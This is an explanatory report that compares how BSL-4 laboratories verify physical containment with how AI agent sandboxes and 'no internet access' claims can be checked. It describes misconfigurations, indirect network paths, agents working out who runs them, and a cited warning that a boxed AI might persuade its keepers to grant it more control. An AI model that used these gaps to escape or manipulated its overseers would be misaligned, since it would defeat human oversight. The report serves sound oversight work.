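# Inspecting physical containment and checking claims that AI systems are isolated

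## What a containment claim says and what makes it checkable

Containment means keeping a dangerous thing inside a defined boundary while people work with it. Microbiologists contain viruses and bacteria, and companies that build artificial intelligence use the same word for keeping an AI system away from computers it should not reach. In both fields, the people in charge make short claims about their boundaries, such as "this laboratory is under negative pressure" or "this model has no internet access", and other people have to decide whether to believe them.

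"Negative pressure" and "no internet access" both mean that a certain way out is shut. In a room under negative pressure, the air pressure is slightly lower than outside, so air moves inward through any gap in the walls. A gauge shows the difference, and a visitor can read it. "No internet access" usually summarises a set of software settings that a visitor cannot see, and the engineer who vouches for them may never have tried to make a connection.

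### The laboratory, the agent and the sandbox

Biosafety level 4, or BSL-4, is the strictest of four standards for laboratories that handle microbes. According to CDC, the US public-health agency, it is for agents that pose a high risk of infection through the air, often kill, and lack a treatment or vaccine, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a guide from the US health department, describes two designs. In a cabinet laboratory, staff handle infectious material only inside a gas-tight cabinet. Air leaves the cabinet through two HEPA filters, which remove nearly all airborne particles. In a suit laboratory, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply and go through decontamination on the way out. The room is kept at lower pressure than its surroundings, while the suit is kept at higher pressure, so a tear blows air away from the wearer. Features like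 these, which provide containment through their physical operation, are called engineering controls.

The OECD defines an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. In practice, a language model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next one. Because nobody can be sure beforehand what the commands will do, developers run them in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that limits software to the system resources it is authorized to use.

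The model is often outside the sandbox. In the tests described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. A statement about "the model" may therefore actually be about where its commands run. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, found that researchers also use "sandbox" for simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised legal trials, and they argue that the shared name gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence that each produces.

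An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. In the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, CISA (2020), two air-gapped systems have no physical connection, and data passes between them only manually, under human control. This definition is unclear about wireless links, because a radio link is arguably not a physical connection. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal to a web-security standards group to add the words "or wirelessly".

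The idea of keeping an advanced AI "in a box" is older than today's agents. *Thinking inside the box* analysed one version, an "Oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that even a perfectly boxed AI affects the world through its answers, and that a skilled one might persuade its keepers to give it more control.

### Five conditions for an inspectable claim

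Inspectability is how well someone other than the operator can test whether a boundary holds. It depends on a boundary drawn in advance, a measurable quantity, a pass mark, a test that another person can repeat, and a consequence for failing.

A laboratory can easily draw its containment boundary. An inspection checklist from CDC calls for a separate building or a clearly demarcated zone, so it is clear which walls, doors and ducts count. An AI developer has to choose where the boundary runs. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine that hosts it, and which outside systems it can reach over a network. "No internet access" covers only the network axis, and even there it can mislead. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Inspect, warns that the setting that cuts off the network applies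 only to processes inside the container, the packaged environment in which commands run. Custom tools and web-search tools may run outside the container and keep their network access. With such a tool switched on, the claim that the model has no internet access would be false even though the sandbox has no network.

Inspectors can check a laboratory's containment by measuring the pressure difference between one space and the next. If the room is at lower pressure than the corridor, air flows inward through every gap between them, including gaps that nobody has found, so a single reading covers them all (though it doesn't cover the drains or the filters). Software isolation has no equivalent measurement. The closest test is to attempt a connection, and a failed attempt is evidence about only one route to one address at one moment.

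A containment claim can have a clear pass mark without a number. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL‑4)/Animal BSL‑4 (ABSL‑4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023) binds US laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins at this level. It sets no figure in pascals for the pressure difference, but it requires laboratories to show that no surge of positive pressure starting in the containment area escapes the boundary when a fan fails, when backup power takes over and when normal power returns. Software can have an equally clear pass mark. At start-up, the system in *Parallax* (2026) makes the agent's process attempt several things that ought to fail, such as reading a known file on the host machine or opening a connection to an unauthorised address. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox is misconfigured. A bare claim of "no internet access" has no pass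 mark, so a reader cannot tell what observation would count against it.

Repeating a test requires a record of the first test and an object that hasn't changed since. Laboratories are well placed to meet both conditions. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Biosafety* lists each requirement as a line to mark yes, no or not applicable, and the program accepts pressure trend lines stored in a building's control system as evidence. Laboratories must also recalibrate their gauges at least annually and repeat the ventilation tests every 365 days and after any major change, including new programming in the building's control system. AI environments change much faster. The Inspect documentation notes that a label for a standard software image can point to a different image after its publisher releases an update, unless the operator pins the exact version. Two people who run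 the same test a month apart may then be testing different environments without knowing it. That is a good reason to check AI environments much more often than laboratories. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation.

The laboratory's advantage is smaller when it comes to consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching US federal law with enforceable penalties for poor biosafety beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which American laboratories treat as their standard, describes itself as advisory. BSL-4 work with listed agents therefore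 carries enforceable penalties, but other work may not. An AI operator can build in its own consequence. The *Parallax* system, for example, will not start if a probe succeeds. This rule acts faster than any regulator, but the operator who installed it can also remove it.

### Four grades of isolation claim

People who say that an AI system is offline may mean any of four things, and the differences matter even though the wording is the same.

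The strongest claim is an air gap, meaning that no cable or radio link connects the system to anything outside it. Data can still cross an air gap, because the standard definition expressly allows people to carry it over by hand. An air gap around an autonomous agent has to enclose the hardware that runs the model. If the model runs in a distant data centre while the agent's commands run on a supposedly isolated computer, either a person is carrying the commands across or the computer is connected.

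The next arrangement is a network that blocks traffic by default. The cables exist, but software blocks all traffic over them unless someone has made an exception. Anthropic, for instance, reports setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Such a claim describes a starting state, so it can be true even if there are exceptions or the default is no longer in force. A default can lapse easily in Inspect. Its automatically generated configuration turns off the container's network, but a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and the underlying software, Docker Compose, allows outbound internet access unless configured otherwise. An engineer who writes a custom file just to set a memory limit, and omits the line that turns off the network, opens the boundary unintentionally. This is a misconfiguration, which here means a setting that leaves a boundary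 open although everyone believes it is closed.

A claim that an agent has access only through approved services is weaker still. The operator keeps a list of permitted destinations and blocks the rest. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes listing by domain (the name of the website or service) as the common way to limit where an agent may connect. The claim doesn't cover what the listed services can contact in turn, so it doesn't rule out an indirect path, meaning a route out through a permitted service. Even with a short list, an agent may learn about its environment. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an agent whose only permitted connections were internal relays to language models still worked out which organisation was running it.

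Much of what people call "no internet access" belongs in this grade. Anthropic's recommended default for cybersecurity evaluations is a hardened sandbox with no internet access and one permitted outside connection, to the interface through which the model runs. The design is sensible and the exception is documented, but someone who hears only "no internet access" would think the sandbox is more isolated than it is.

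The weakest grade is a sentence in the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts work, telling it that it is offline. The sentence blocks nothing and is evidence only of what its writer believed, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports tests in which this happened because a misconfiguration had left internet access open. A false sentence can also do harm, because a model that believes it may mistake real computers for parts of an exercise. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction can't turn out to be false, but it works only if the model obeys, so it can supplement containment but not replace it.

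The grades rank kinds of barrier, but a particular barrier can be better or worse than is typical of its kind. A carefully tested list of three permitted services may well contain a system better than an air gap across which staff carry unchecked storage devices every day. When a system combines several barriers, it helps to apply a rule from Singh and colleagues that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Excellent separation between a sandbox and its host machine therefore does not raise confidence in "no internet access" if nobody has examined the one service that the sandbox may contact.

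### Design, operation and outside knowledge

Much confusion about containment comes from running together three questions. Was the boundary well designed? Is it working now? Can an outsider know?

The Federal Select Agent Program distinguishes design verification from operational verification. Design verification provides evidence that containment will hold during normal operation and during failures. Operational verification shows that the built system is performing as intended. The laboratory must repeat this check each year because fans wear out and alarms stop working even when the design is sound.

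The same distinction between design and current state applies to AI sandboxes. *Tracekit Box* makes a design argument when it explains that containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw affects all of them, whereas a virtual machine puts a hardware-enforced boundary around each job. The argument is sound, but it has no bearing on whether someone has left the network on. Anthropic's account of its own shortcomings in 2026 describes both kinds of problem. The company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which is a design weakness. It also lacked an established process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed where it was meant to be, so it had no dependable way to notice when that layer was open.

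A boundary can be well designed and working properly without anyone outside the operator being able to check it. *Tracekit Box* is, to its makers' knowledge, the only agent sandbox that, as shipped, records its decisions about outgoing connections in a form that a third party can verify. Without such records, an outsider depends on access that the operator grants. Anthropic, for example, has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and employees for an investigation of the 2026 incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

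## Testing the engineering controls of a BSL-4 laboratory

A BSL-4 laboratory in the United States must show at least once a year that its engineering controls still work. The Federal Select Agent Program first spelled out these tests in February 2023. Before then, according to its *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), it had a verification policy for level 3 laboratories but not for level 4. The laboratory runs and documents the tests itself, and inspectors review them against a checklist.

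Canada tests much the same equipment at different intervals. The table compares the American intervals with those for Canada's highest containment level, taken from the Public Health Agency's *Canadian Biosafety Standard, Third Edition* (2022).

| Control | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Inward airflow | Daily check; yearly recalibration of gauges | Daily check; yearly smoke test at doors |
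| Fan and power failure | Yearly | Before opening, then every 10 years |
| Door interlocks | "Ongoing, routine" testing | Yearly |
| Room airtightness | Ongoing search for cracks; pressure-decay test optional | Yearly pressure-decay test |
| HEPA filters | Yearly | Yearly |
| Chemical shower | Yearly | Yearly |
| Breathing air | Yearly test of air quality, main and backup | Yearly, including the switch to backup |
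| Suits | Not on the policy's yearly list | Yearly, with further checks according to risk |
| Autoclaves and liquid waste | Yearly, with live spores | Yearly, with spores, chemical indicators or sensors |
| Alarms | All alarms, yearly | Ventilation alarms, with the fan-failure tests |

The United States and Canada are each stricter in some respects. American laboratories simulate a fan failure ten times as often as Canadian ones, while Canada sets a numerical limit on how much pressure a sealed room may lose. Both countries require new tests after significant changes, so these intervals are maximums.

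### Airflow in normal running

Exhaust fans keep the laboratory at negative pressure by pulling more air out than supply fans push in. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories* calls for a pressure display inside the laboratory and another outside, where staff can read it before they go in.

The pressure reading passes if it matches the laboratory's own design. The pressure differences are tiny. *Boundary Integrity Testing of CL3 (BSL3) Biological Containment Laboratories*, a white paper by Ziegler and Tremblay (2019) for the engineering firm Merrick, cites a US agricultural guideline for level 3 of 0.05 inches of water, or about 12 pascals, which is roughly one eight-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Recalibration is on the yearly list because a gauge that has drifted by a few pascals could make a failing room appear to pass.

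Smoke provides a second, independent check of airflow. The tester holds a smoke pencil beside a door, where it releases a thin thread of smoke without pushing it in any direction. If the thread bends into the laboratory, air is moving the right way. At an airtight door, the thread should not move past the seal. The Public Health Agency of Canada suggests keeping a video of the test, which gives an outsider better evidence than a completed checklist.

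A good pressure reading doesn't prove that the walls are sound. As Ziegler and Tremblay point out, a laboratory can keep air moving inward through even the leakiest room by extracting more of it. The gauge shows that the fans are overcoming the leaks, and if the fans stop, air can leave through the same holes. A bend full of water normally blocks each drain, but if the water dries out, a ventilation failure can send contaminated air down the pipe. Staff have to top up these water seals or cap the drains they don't use.

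### When a fan or the power fails

The worst simple failure is an exhaust fan that stops while the supply fan keeps running. The room pressure then rises and pushes contaminated air out through the gaps. To prevent this, the Federal Select Agent Program requires a spare exhaust fan and an interlock between supply and exhaust. An interlock is a control that stops one device from running or opening unless another is in a safe state. The program only recommends a spare supply fan, which makes sense because losing supply air lowers the room pressure.

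To test all this, laboratory staff have to cause failures deliberately. They stop a working fan and watch whether the spare takes over. They also cut normal power and watch the change to the backup supply. Then they restore normal power and watch the change back, because the fans and dampers (the movable plates that close off ducts) have to readjust a second time.

Under the American criterion, a laboratory passes if no reversed airflow escapes its boundary, but the pressure trace from the building's control system can't always show whether any has. The training slides in the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification* explain that, in level 3 laboratories, a brief, weak rise above outside pressure doesn't necessarily mean that air has left. The tester may repeat the failure test with a smoke stick, or a container of dry ice and water, at the foot of the closed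 door. If the smoke or vapour stays put or moves inward, the laboratory can pass despite the pressure rise.

Canada's pass criterion is looser because it prohibits only "sustained" reversed airflow at the critical doors, so a brief reversal can pass. Canada also accepts that some safety cabinets with their own exhaust fans may briefly blow air back towards the worker when the fan fails, and asks laboratories to minimise this where they can't eliminate it. Canadian laboratories test their emergency power every year, but they may use a simulated electrical load if a live one isn't possible. A test with a simulated load shows that the generator can carry the load, but not that the fans restart in the right order.

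For fan-failure tests, the American interval is clearly better than the Canadian one of ten years, which is long enough for motors to wear and dampers to stick. Between tests, the only Canadian safeguard is a rule that requires a new test after a relevant change or at the regulator's request. The American policy lists repeated ventilation failures, alarms that fail to sound and broken interlocks between supply and exhaust as major problems, and any of these could occur without a change to the building.

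### Doors and interlocks

Staff enter a suit laboratory through an airlock, a small room with an airtight door at each end. An interlock keeps both doors from opening at once, which would connect the laboratory to the outside. To test the interlock, the tester opens each door in turn and tries to open the other, which must stay shut every time.

Interlocks also need an override so that people can escape in an emergency, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to test the override too. The override weakens the barrier, because if someone uses it and doesn't reset it, both doors can open at the same time even though the interlock has no fault.

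Checking that the second door won't open doesn't test the door seals, which can fail separately. Some airtight doors have a gasket that inflates against the frame, so a worn gasket or a lost air supply leaves a gap even when the door is closed and locked. The core checklist therefore lists door gaskets among the systems on emergency power, along with the exhaust system and the alarms.

### Room airtightness

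Airtight walls matter most when the ventilation is off. This happens in accidents and whenever staff shut it down to fill a sealed room with a gas that kills microbes. For level 3 laboratories, Ziegler and Tremblay worry more about this gas escaping than about microbes escaping, because staff there handle microbes mostly inside safety cabinets.

For a pressure-decay test, staff close the doors and dampers, use a fan to bring the room to a set pressure above or below its surroundings, isolate it, and record how fast the difference disappears. Under Canada's old limit, which a US agricultural standard shared, a room starting at 500 pascals could lose no more than 250 over 20 minutes in each of two consecutive tests. Many descriptions of BSL-4 testing still give those figures, but the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Handbook, Second Edition* (2016) now carries a notice that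 the standard they come from lapsed on 1 April 2023. The current limit is a loss of at most 50% of the room's maximum operational pressure over 20 minutes, again in two consecutive tests.

The new rule is not necessarily easier to pass. Ziegler and Tremblay convert between test pressures by assuming that leakage rises with the square root of pressure. If so, a room that starts at 125 pascals loses half its pressure in half the time it would take starting at 500, so it needs smaller holes to pass. But a test at lower pressure puts less strain on the joints and might miss one that opens only at higher pressure.

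The old limit was strict, as an illustrative calculation for a small laboratory of 66 cubic metres shows. A change of 250 pascals is about 0.25% of atmospheric pressure, so the room could gain or lose about 0.25% of its air, or some 160 litres, in 20 minutes. That is less than 0.14 litres a second. The German guideline for level 4 would allow the same room about 1.3 litres a second at 250 pascals, and the Australian and New Zealand standard recommends at most 2 litres a second at 200 pascals. Three laboratories could therefore all describe their rooms as "airtight" even though their leak rates differed tenfold.

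The standards also differ in how they treat room size. A pressure-decay limit allows a larger room to leak more air in total. The Australian limit on total leakage is the same for every room, so a room twice the size has to be about twice as well sealed. Ziegler and Tremblay find this hard to justify when the materials and methods are the same. Defenders reply that a fixed limit encourages designers to build smaller and safer rooms, and that all the leakage allowed for a large room might escape through one hole, next to somebody in the corridor. The second argument is a good one, because a pressure-decay test measures the total leak but doesn't show where it is.

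Testers can locate leaks by moving a smoke pencil around pipes, cables, windows and door frames and watching for places where the thread of smoke bends. The result depends heavily on the tester's skill, so smoke is a poor basis for deciding whether a laboratory passes. The white paper therefore recommends using smoke or soap bubbles to find and repair the visible leaks, then measuring the leakage that remains.

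The pressure-decay test is sensitive to temperature. Warming the air in a sealed room by 1°C raises its pressure by about 350 pascals, more than the loss that the old Canadian limit allowed. In a room under suction, slight warming therefore looks like a leak, and slight cooling can hide one. Requiring two passes in a row gives some protection, but a pressure record is weak evidence without a temperature record.

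### Filters tested in place

Air leaving a BSL-4 suit laboratory passes through two HEPA filters in series. Large particles hit the filter fibres, and very small ones drift into them by random motion. Particles between these sizes, at about 0.3 micrometres, get through most easily, and a HEPA filter must stop at least 99.97% of them.

Technicians test each filter in place because one that was certified at the factory may no longer be sound after installation. They release a fine oil mist upstream and compare its concentration on the two sides of the filter. In a probe test, they measure the downstream air as a whole, and the filter passes if it removes at least 99.97% of the mist. In a scan test, they move the instrument across the filter's face and edges to look for local leaks.

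The scan finds faults that the probe can miss because the probe measures only average leakage across the filter. A pinhole that lets 0.01% of the air through unfiltered adds only 0.01 percentage points to the total leakage, so a filter that was slightly better than required would still pass the probe test. The scan can also find a bad gasket or a filter that sits crookedly in its frame. Canada requires a scan unless one is impossible, in which case it accepts a probe test. The American policy lets the laboratory choose the method, as long as the method and the pass mark are "appropriate". An outsider who reads "filters certified" in an American report should ask which test the technician ran.

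Two filters give far more protection than one, at least on paper. Suppose, as an illustration, that each filter passes 0.03% of the particles that reach it. The pair then passes

0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009,

or 9 particles in 100 million. The multiplication is valid only if the two filters fail independently. In practice they share an airstream and may share a manufacturer, an installer and a decontamination gas, so a single cause can damage both. Suppose that one installation in a thousand has a shared fault that lets 1% of particles past each filter. Averaged over all installations, that rare fault alone lets through 10 particles in 100 million, more than the sound filters do. A hole in the duct before the first filter is worse still, since air that leaves there meets neither filter. The core checklist accordingly wants the filters as close to the laboratory as practicable.

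The checklist requires housings in which technicians can scan each filter in the pair separately. If they tested the pair as a single unit, it would pass even with one filter missing, because the other would still stop 99.97% of the mist.

Small filters on the vents of waste tanks and autoclaves need a different test. Most laboratories check whether water under pressure can get through them, because most manufacturers advise against using the oil mist on these filters.

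### Suits, breathing air and the chemical shower

Staff test a suit by inflating it and checking that it holds pressure. They also inspect the seams, zip and cuffs, where leaks are most likely. The manufacturer sets the pass mark. The Public Health Agency of Canada suggests that a laboratory may need to pressure-test some suits weekly or before every use, depending on their age and how often people wear them. That seems right, since people bend the suits and drag them past equipment as they work.

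A suit's protection depends on its air supply. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* requires spare compressors, failure alarms and enough emergency air for everyone inside to get out. The American policy calls for a yearly assessment of main and backup air quality. Canada's test is more demanding because it covers pressure, volume and flow with the maximum number of suits connected, as well as the switch from the main supply to the backup. An air-quality test alone could miss a backup supply that fails when ten people use it at once.

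On the way out, the wearer stands under a chemical shower that disinfects the outside of the suit. Boston University's *BSL-4 Laboratory Decontamination Plan* (2014), part of a permit application to the city's health commission, describes 26 nozzles that spray disinfectant for three minutes, followed by a four-minute rinse. The yearly American check covers the delivery equipment, the alarms and the liquid's electrical conductivity, which indicates its chemical strength. A conductivity test can detect disinfectant that is too dilute, but not a blocked nozzle that leaves the back of the suit dry.

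Canada also requires proof that the shower kills microbes. Testers can put a known quantity of a harmless microbe, at least as resistant to the disinfectant as the pathogen it stands in for, on samples of different materials and run the shower. Evidence from other uses of the same disinfectant wouldn't be enough, because the contact time can differ. For example, the Boston plan requires at least ten minutes of contact when staff use the product on benches and equipment, much longer than the shower's spray lasts.

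People still have to leave if the chemical shower fails, so American laboratories need another way to disinfect suits, such as a tank that feeds disinfectant by gravity.

### Autoclaves and room decontamination

An autoclave kills microbes with pressurised steam. In a BSL-4 laboratory it sits in the wall, with one door on each side, and the outer door must stay locked until the cycle has finished. A flexible airtight seal closes the gap between it and the wall, and the gas that leaves the chamber is filtered or treated another way. A full check therefore covers the doors, the seal and the gas treatment as well as the heat.

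Boston University validates a cycle, or proves that it works, before relying on it. Staff first map the temperature inside the chamber to find cold spots. They then place temperature recorders and vials of bacterial spores inside the largest load they expect to run. Each vial holds more than a million spores of *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, a species that is unusually resistant to heat. After the cycle, staff keep the vials warm to see whether anything grows. The cycle passes only if it kills every spore on three consecutive runs.

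An overfilled autoclave may heat the chamber properly but leave the middle of the waste cool, so the position of the indicator vial matters as much as its contents. Under the Boston plan, every laboratory autoclave run includes indicators, and the load is held until the result is in, which takes 24 hours to seven days. Federal policy calls for a spore test only once a year unless the laboratory's own rules or risk assessment call for more.

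In animal carcasses larger than mice, melted fat tends to clog the vents of the spore vials, so the laboratory relies on temperature instead. It finds the longest time that any carcass takes to reach 121.1°C and adds an hour and a safety margin.

For a whole room, staff place spore strips at various heights and release a gas such as formaldehyde. Boston typically uses 30 places with three strips at each. For routine use, the room passes if no more than two places show growth, on one strip each, because strips sometimes pick up stray bacteria after the treatment. Growth on two strips at the same place means failure, since stray bacteria are less likely to have reached both strips than the gas is to have missed that spot. Nobody may enter until the results are known.

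### Liquid waste

An effluent decontamination system collects liquid from sinks, floor drains and chemical showers and treats it before it reaches the sewer. Boston's system has three 1,500-gallon tanks, each heated by steam in an outer jacket. The validated cycle is 121°C for 60 minutes. Staff set the controller to 123°C because the first tests showed that the higher setting was needed to bring all the liquid to 121°C. The system won't discharge a batch that fails to meet any of the programmed conditions, and staff check and archive a record of every batch.

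The heat kills by proportion. Each interval at a given temperature kills the same fraction of the microbes still alive, so the number of survivors is

starting number × 10^(−treatment time ÷ time for a tenfold reduction).

For example, if a batch holds 1 million spores and every 2 minutes at 121°C kills 90% of those still alive, 30 minutes gives 15 tenfold reductions. The expected number of survivors is then one billionth of a spore, so about one batch in a billion would contain a live one.

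If the tank runs 10°C too cold and each tenfold reduction takes 20 minutes, the same half hour gives only 1.5 reductions, and about 32,000 spores survive. The timer shows 30 minutes and the liquid looks the same in both cases, so an inspector can tell them apart only from the temperature record. Extending the colder cycle to an hour would still leave 1,000 survivors.

Smaller errors show why a laboratory needs both spores and a temperature record. If the time for each reduction keeps changing with temperature at the same rate, a tank that runs 3°C too cold gives about 7.5 reductions in half an hour, half the 15 it would give at the right temperature. A vial of a million spores would still come out sterile, and the tank would pass, about 97 times in 100. A sterile vial proves roughly a millionfold kill, but the laboratory needs the temperature record to see how much margin lies beyond that.

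The temperature record has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the sensor's accuracy and position. If a sensor reads 10°C too high, the record can look perfect while 32,000 spores survive. An accurate sensor in a warm part of the tank would miss a cold corner. Boston's validation addresses both problems by lowering a frame of temperature sensors into the tank, with a spore vial beside each sensor. Every sensor must stay at or above 121.1°C for an hour in each of three consecutive runs.

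The routine check is less thorough. Every three months, staff put three vials of spores into an oil-filled tube that crosses the tank diagonally. The tank heats the spores, but they never touch the waste, so the check wouldn't reveal microbes that survived inside a lump of solid matter.

### Alarms and the instruments behind the tests

An alarm that has been silent all year may be broken, and the only way to find out is to trigger it. The American policy requires laboratories to check every alarm each year, including those for exhaust, breathing air, security and the devices that stop water flowing back into the mains. Laboratories must also verify the alarm messages that the building's control system sends, because a horn can sound in an empty plant room while the message fails to reach the engineer on duty.

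Any test with a pass mark in pascals, degrees or per cent depends on the accuracy of an instrument. Canada requires laboratories to keep certificates showing that each test instrument's calibration was valid on the day of the test. The rule covers mist detectors, pressure gauges and temperature sensors, among others, and laboratories must keep the test results for at least five years. The certificates are some of the most useful documents an outsider can ask for, because one faulty instrument can make a year of good results unreliable.

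### Direct tests, proxies and the limits of a full pass

Some of these tests directly observe the result that matters, such as smoke moving inward, a filter stopping mist or spores failing to grow. Others rely on a proxy, a condition that ought to produce the result, such as a pressure reading, a set temperature or the conductivity of a disinfectant. Proxies are easy to check continuously, so they cover every batch and every hour. Direct tests are slow and done only occasionally, but they can reveal that a proxy no longer indicates the result.

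The two kinds of check work best together. For waste treatment, the Federal Select Agent Program requires a laboratory to repeat the spore test at least yearly and to verify that the volume, pressure and temperature settings haven't changed since the cycle last passed one. A laboratory that can produce only proxies has shown that its equipment is behaving as usual, but is still assuming that the usual behaviour is good enough.

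Even direct tests use oil mist in place of infectious droplets and heat-resistant spores in place of viruses. The spores are usually a cautious choice, because they are much harder to kill than the viruses in these laboratories. But Canada's standard warns that common methods such as fumigation don't completely inactivate prions, the misfolded proteins behind some fatal brain diseases. A test strip with no surviving spores is therefore weak evidence that prions have been inactivated.

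Passing every test shows only that the laboratory's engineering controls worked on the days of the tests. A gasket can tear the next morning, and until the next verification, only the daily checks can catch it. The tests also mostly cover one failure at a time. A laboratory that handles a failed fan and a power cut in separate tests may not have shown that it can handle a power cut while the spare fan is out for repair.

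The tests do not cover some routes out of the laboratory. American rules allow water from toilets and personal showers to enter the sewer untreated, because people have already disinfected and taken off their suits by then. A more important route is the material that laboratories send out deliberately. Researchers kill a virus with radiation or chemicals so that colleagues can study it in an ordinary laboratory, and the checklist requires data showing that the method leaves nothing alive. If the method fails on a particular sample, a person will carry live virus out even if the doors, showers and airlocks all work correctly.

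## Who inspects high-containment laboratories and what inspections have missed

A laboratory runs its own containment tests, so government inspectors depend heavily on evidence it has produced. They read its records, walk through the rooms, question the staff and decide whether the work may continue. A team that visits for a week needs those records because it can't watch a year of waste batches, but it can easily miss anything the laboratory never measured or measured badly.

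### How well laboratories inspect themselves

CDC and the US Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a list of pathogens and toxins called "select agents". Every organisation registered with the program must name a Responsible Official, who must ensure that, at least once a year, someone inspects each room where staff use or store these agents.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) examined these self-inspections at 21 organisations. Eighteen had inspected every relevant area in each year from 2013 to 2015. One had done none, because its previous official hadn't understood that they were required. CDC inspected that organisation only once in the three years, in June 2015, and recorded 55 findings.

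Self-inspections also found much less than CDC did. On average, the organisations found problems under about one of the ten sections of the regulations that apply to self-inspections, while CDC's inspectors found problems under five. No organisation found a problem under a section where CDC found none. Part of the gap may be because six organisations inspected themselves after CDC's visit, when they may already have fixed the faults. The other 14 inspected themselves before CDC came and still missed problems. Of the 24 CDC inspectors who answered a survey, 15 thought self-inspections weren't always thorough enough, and some blamed an unwillingness to report bad results.

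The study is a reason to give a signed self-inspection less weight than a dated instrument record. It doesn't show that laboratories test their filters or fans badly, because the sample wasn't random and many findings concerned plans and training records.

### A US inspection from notice to follow-up

Inspectors may enter any registered site and copy its records without warning, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*. In practice, they announce the full inspection before each registration renewal, which happens at least every three years, and may propose dates six months ahead. Other visits can be unannounced, which usually means the laboratory is told the day before or the same day. The program inspects BSL-4 laboratories every year.

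Before they arrive, inspectors read the laboratory's registration, its safety plans and its answers to earlier findings. They sometimes also read its publications and funding records for more detail on its research. The visit lasts between one day and two weeks, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018). Inspectors normally start in the laboratories and storage areas, where they check samples against the inventory, and then move on to the ventilation plant. They mostly review records and hold interviews afterwards.

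Inspectors grade each finding as low, moderate or serious. A serious finding involves an immediate threat to health or a need for systemic improvement. The program aims to send the full report within 30 business days. It sends findings that need immediate action within 10 business days, and the laboratory then has 10 business days to respond. The program can suspend one activity and let the rest continue.

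To close a finding, the laboratory uploads proof that it has corrected the problem. Inspectors often check the correction on site at a later inspection, but the finding may be closed before they see it. If the problems are systemic, the laboratory can agree to a corrective action plan, and the program monitors its progress. A laboratory that declines must fix everything within 30 days or risk losing its registration. The program can also refer a case for civil fines, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

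### What inspectors find

The program's figures for 2019 to 2023 cover all registered laboratories, most of which work below BSL-4. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* gives these totals:

| Year | Inspections | Unannounced | Findings | Serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 90 | 830 | 56 |
| 2020 | 149 | 16 | 513 | 34 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0 | 674 | 34 |
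| 2022 | 198 | 4 | 658 | 12 |
| 2023 | 198 | 81 | 771 | 28 |

Three-quarters of the findings were of low severity. Only 119 repeated an earlier finding at the same organisation, and most of those concerned training or biosafety. This suggests that laboratories find it easier to repair equipment than to change how people work.

The Federal Select Agent Program says serious findings fell significantly, from 6.7% of all findings in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023. But the share had dropped to 1.8% in 2022 before doubling in 2023, when unannounced visits returned in large numbers. Laboratories may have become safer, or inspectors may have seen less during the pandemic. In 2021, 106 of the 206 inspections were entirely remote and only 19 were entirely on site, according to the program's *Future of FSAP Inspections* (2022). An inspector can read a filter certificate on a screen but is unlikely to notice a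 propped-open door. The program also reports an average of 3.1 findings per inspection for 2023, although its own totals for that year give 3.9.

In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 196 inspections and 230 registered organisations. Eight had approval for BSL-4 work: five federal bodies, two academic institutions and one private non-profit. The program suspended nobody that year. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports, which implies about 169 inspections after adjusting for those reported the year after they took place. Two findings required immediate action. A 43-day lapse in government funding that autumn limited the program's staffing and delayed 19 reports.

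Laboratories also report their own accidents. They reported 273 "releases" in 2024, a term that covers any exposure of a worker, including a needle-stick or an animal bite. Unregistered organisations sent in 190 of the reports, and one typical cause is a diagnostic laboratory handling a sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. None of the 273 caused illness. The program also reports that, since 2003, regulated work with select agents has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illness among the public, though this does not rule out workers who fell ill and recovered.

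In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, criticised the Federal Select Agent Program for not being structurally independent of all the laboratories it inspects. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program and also run some of those laboratories. GAO also warned that inspections might not focus on the riskiest activities, and the program agreed to build more risk assessment into them.

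### What the public can see

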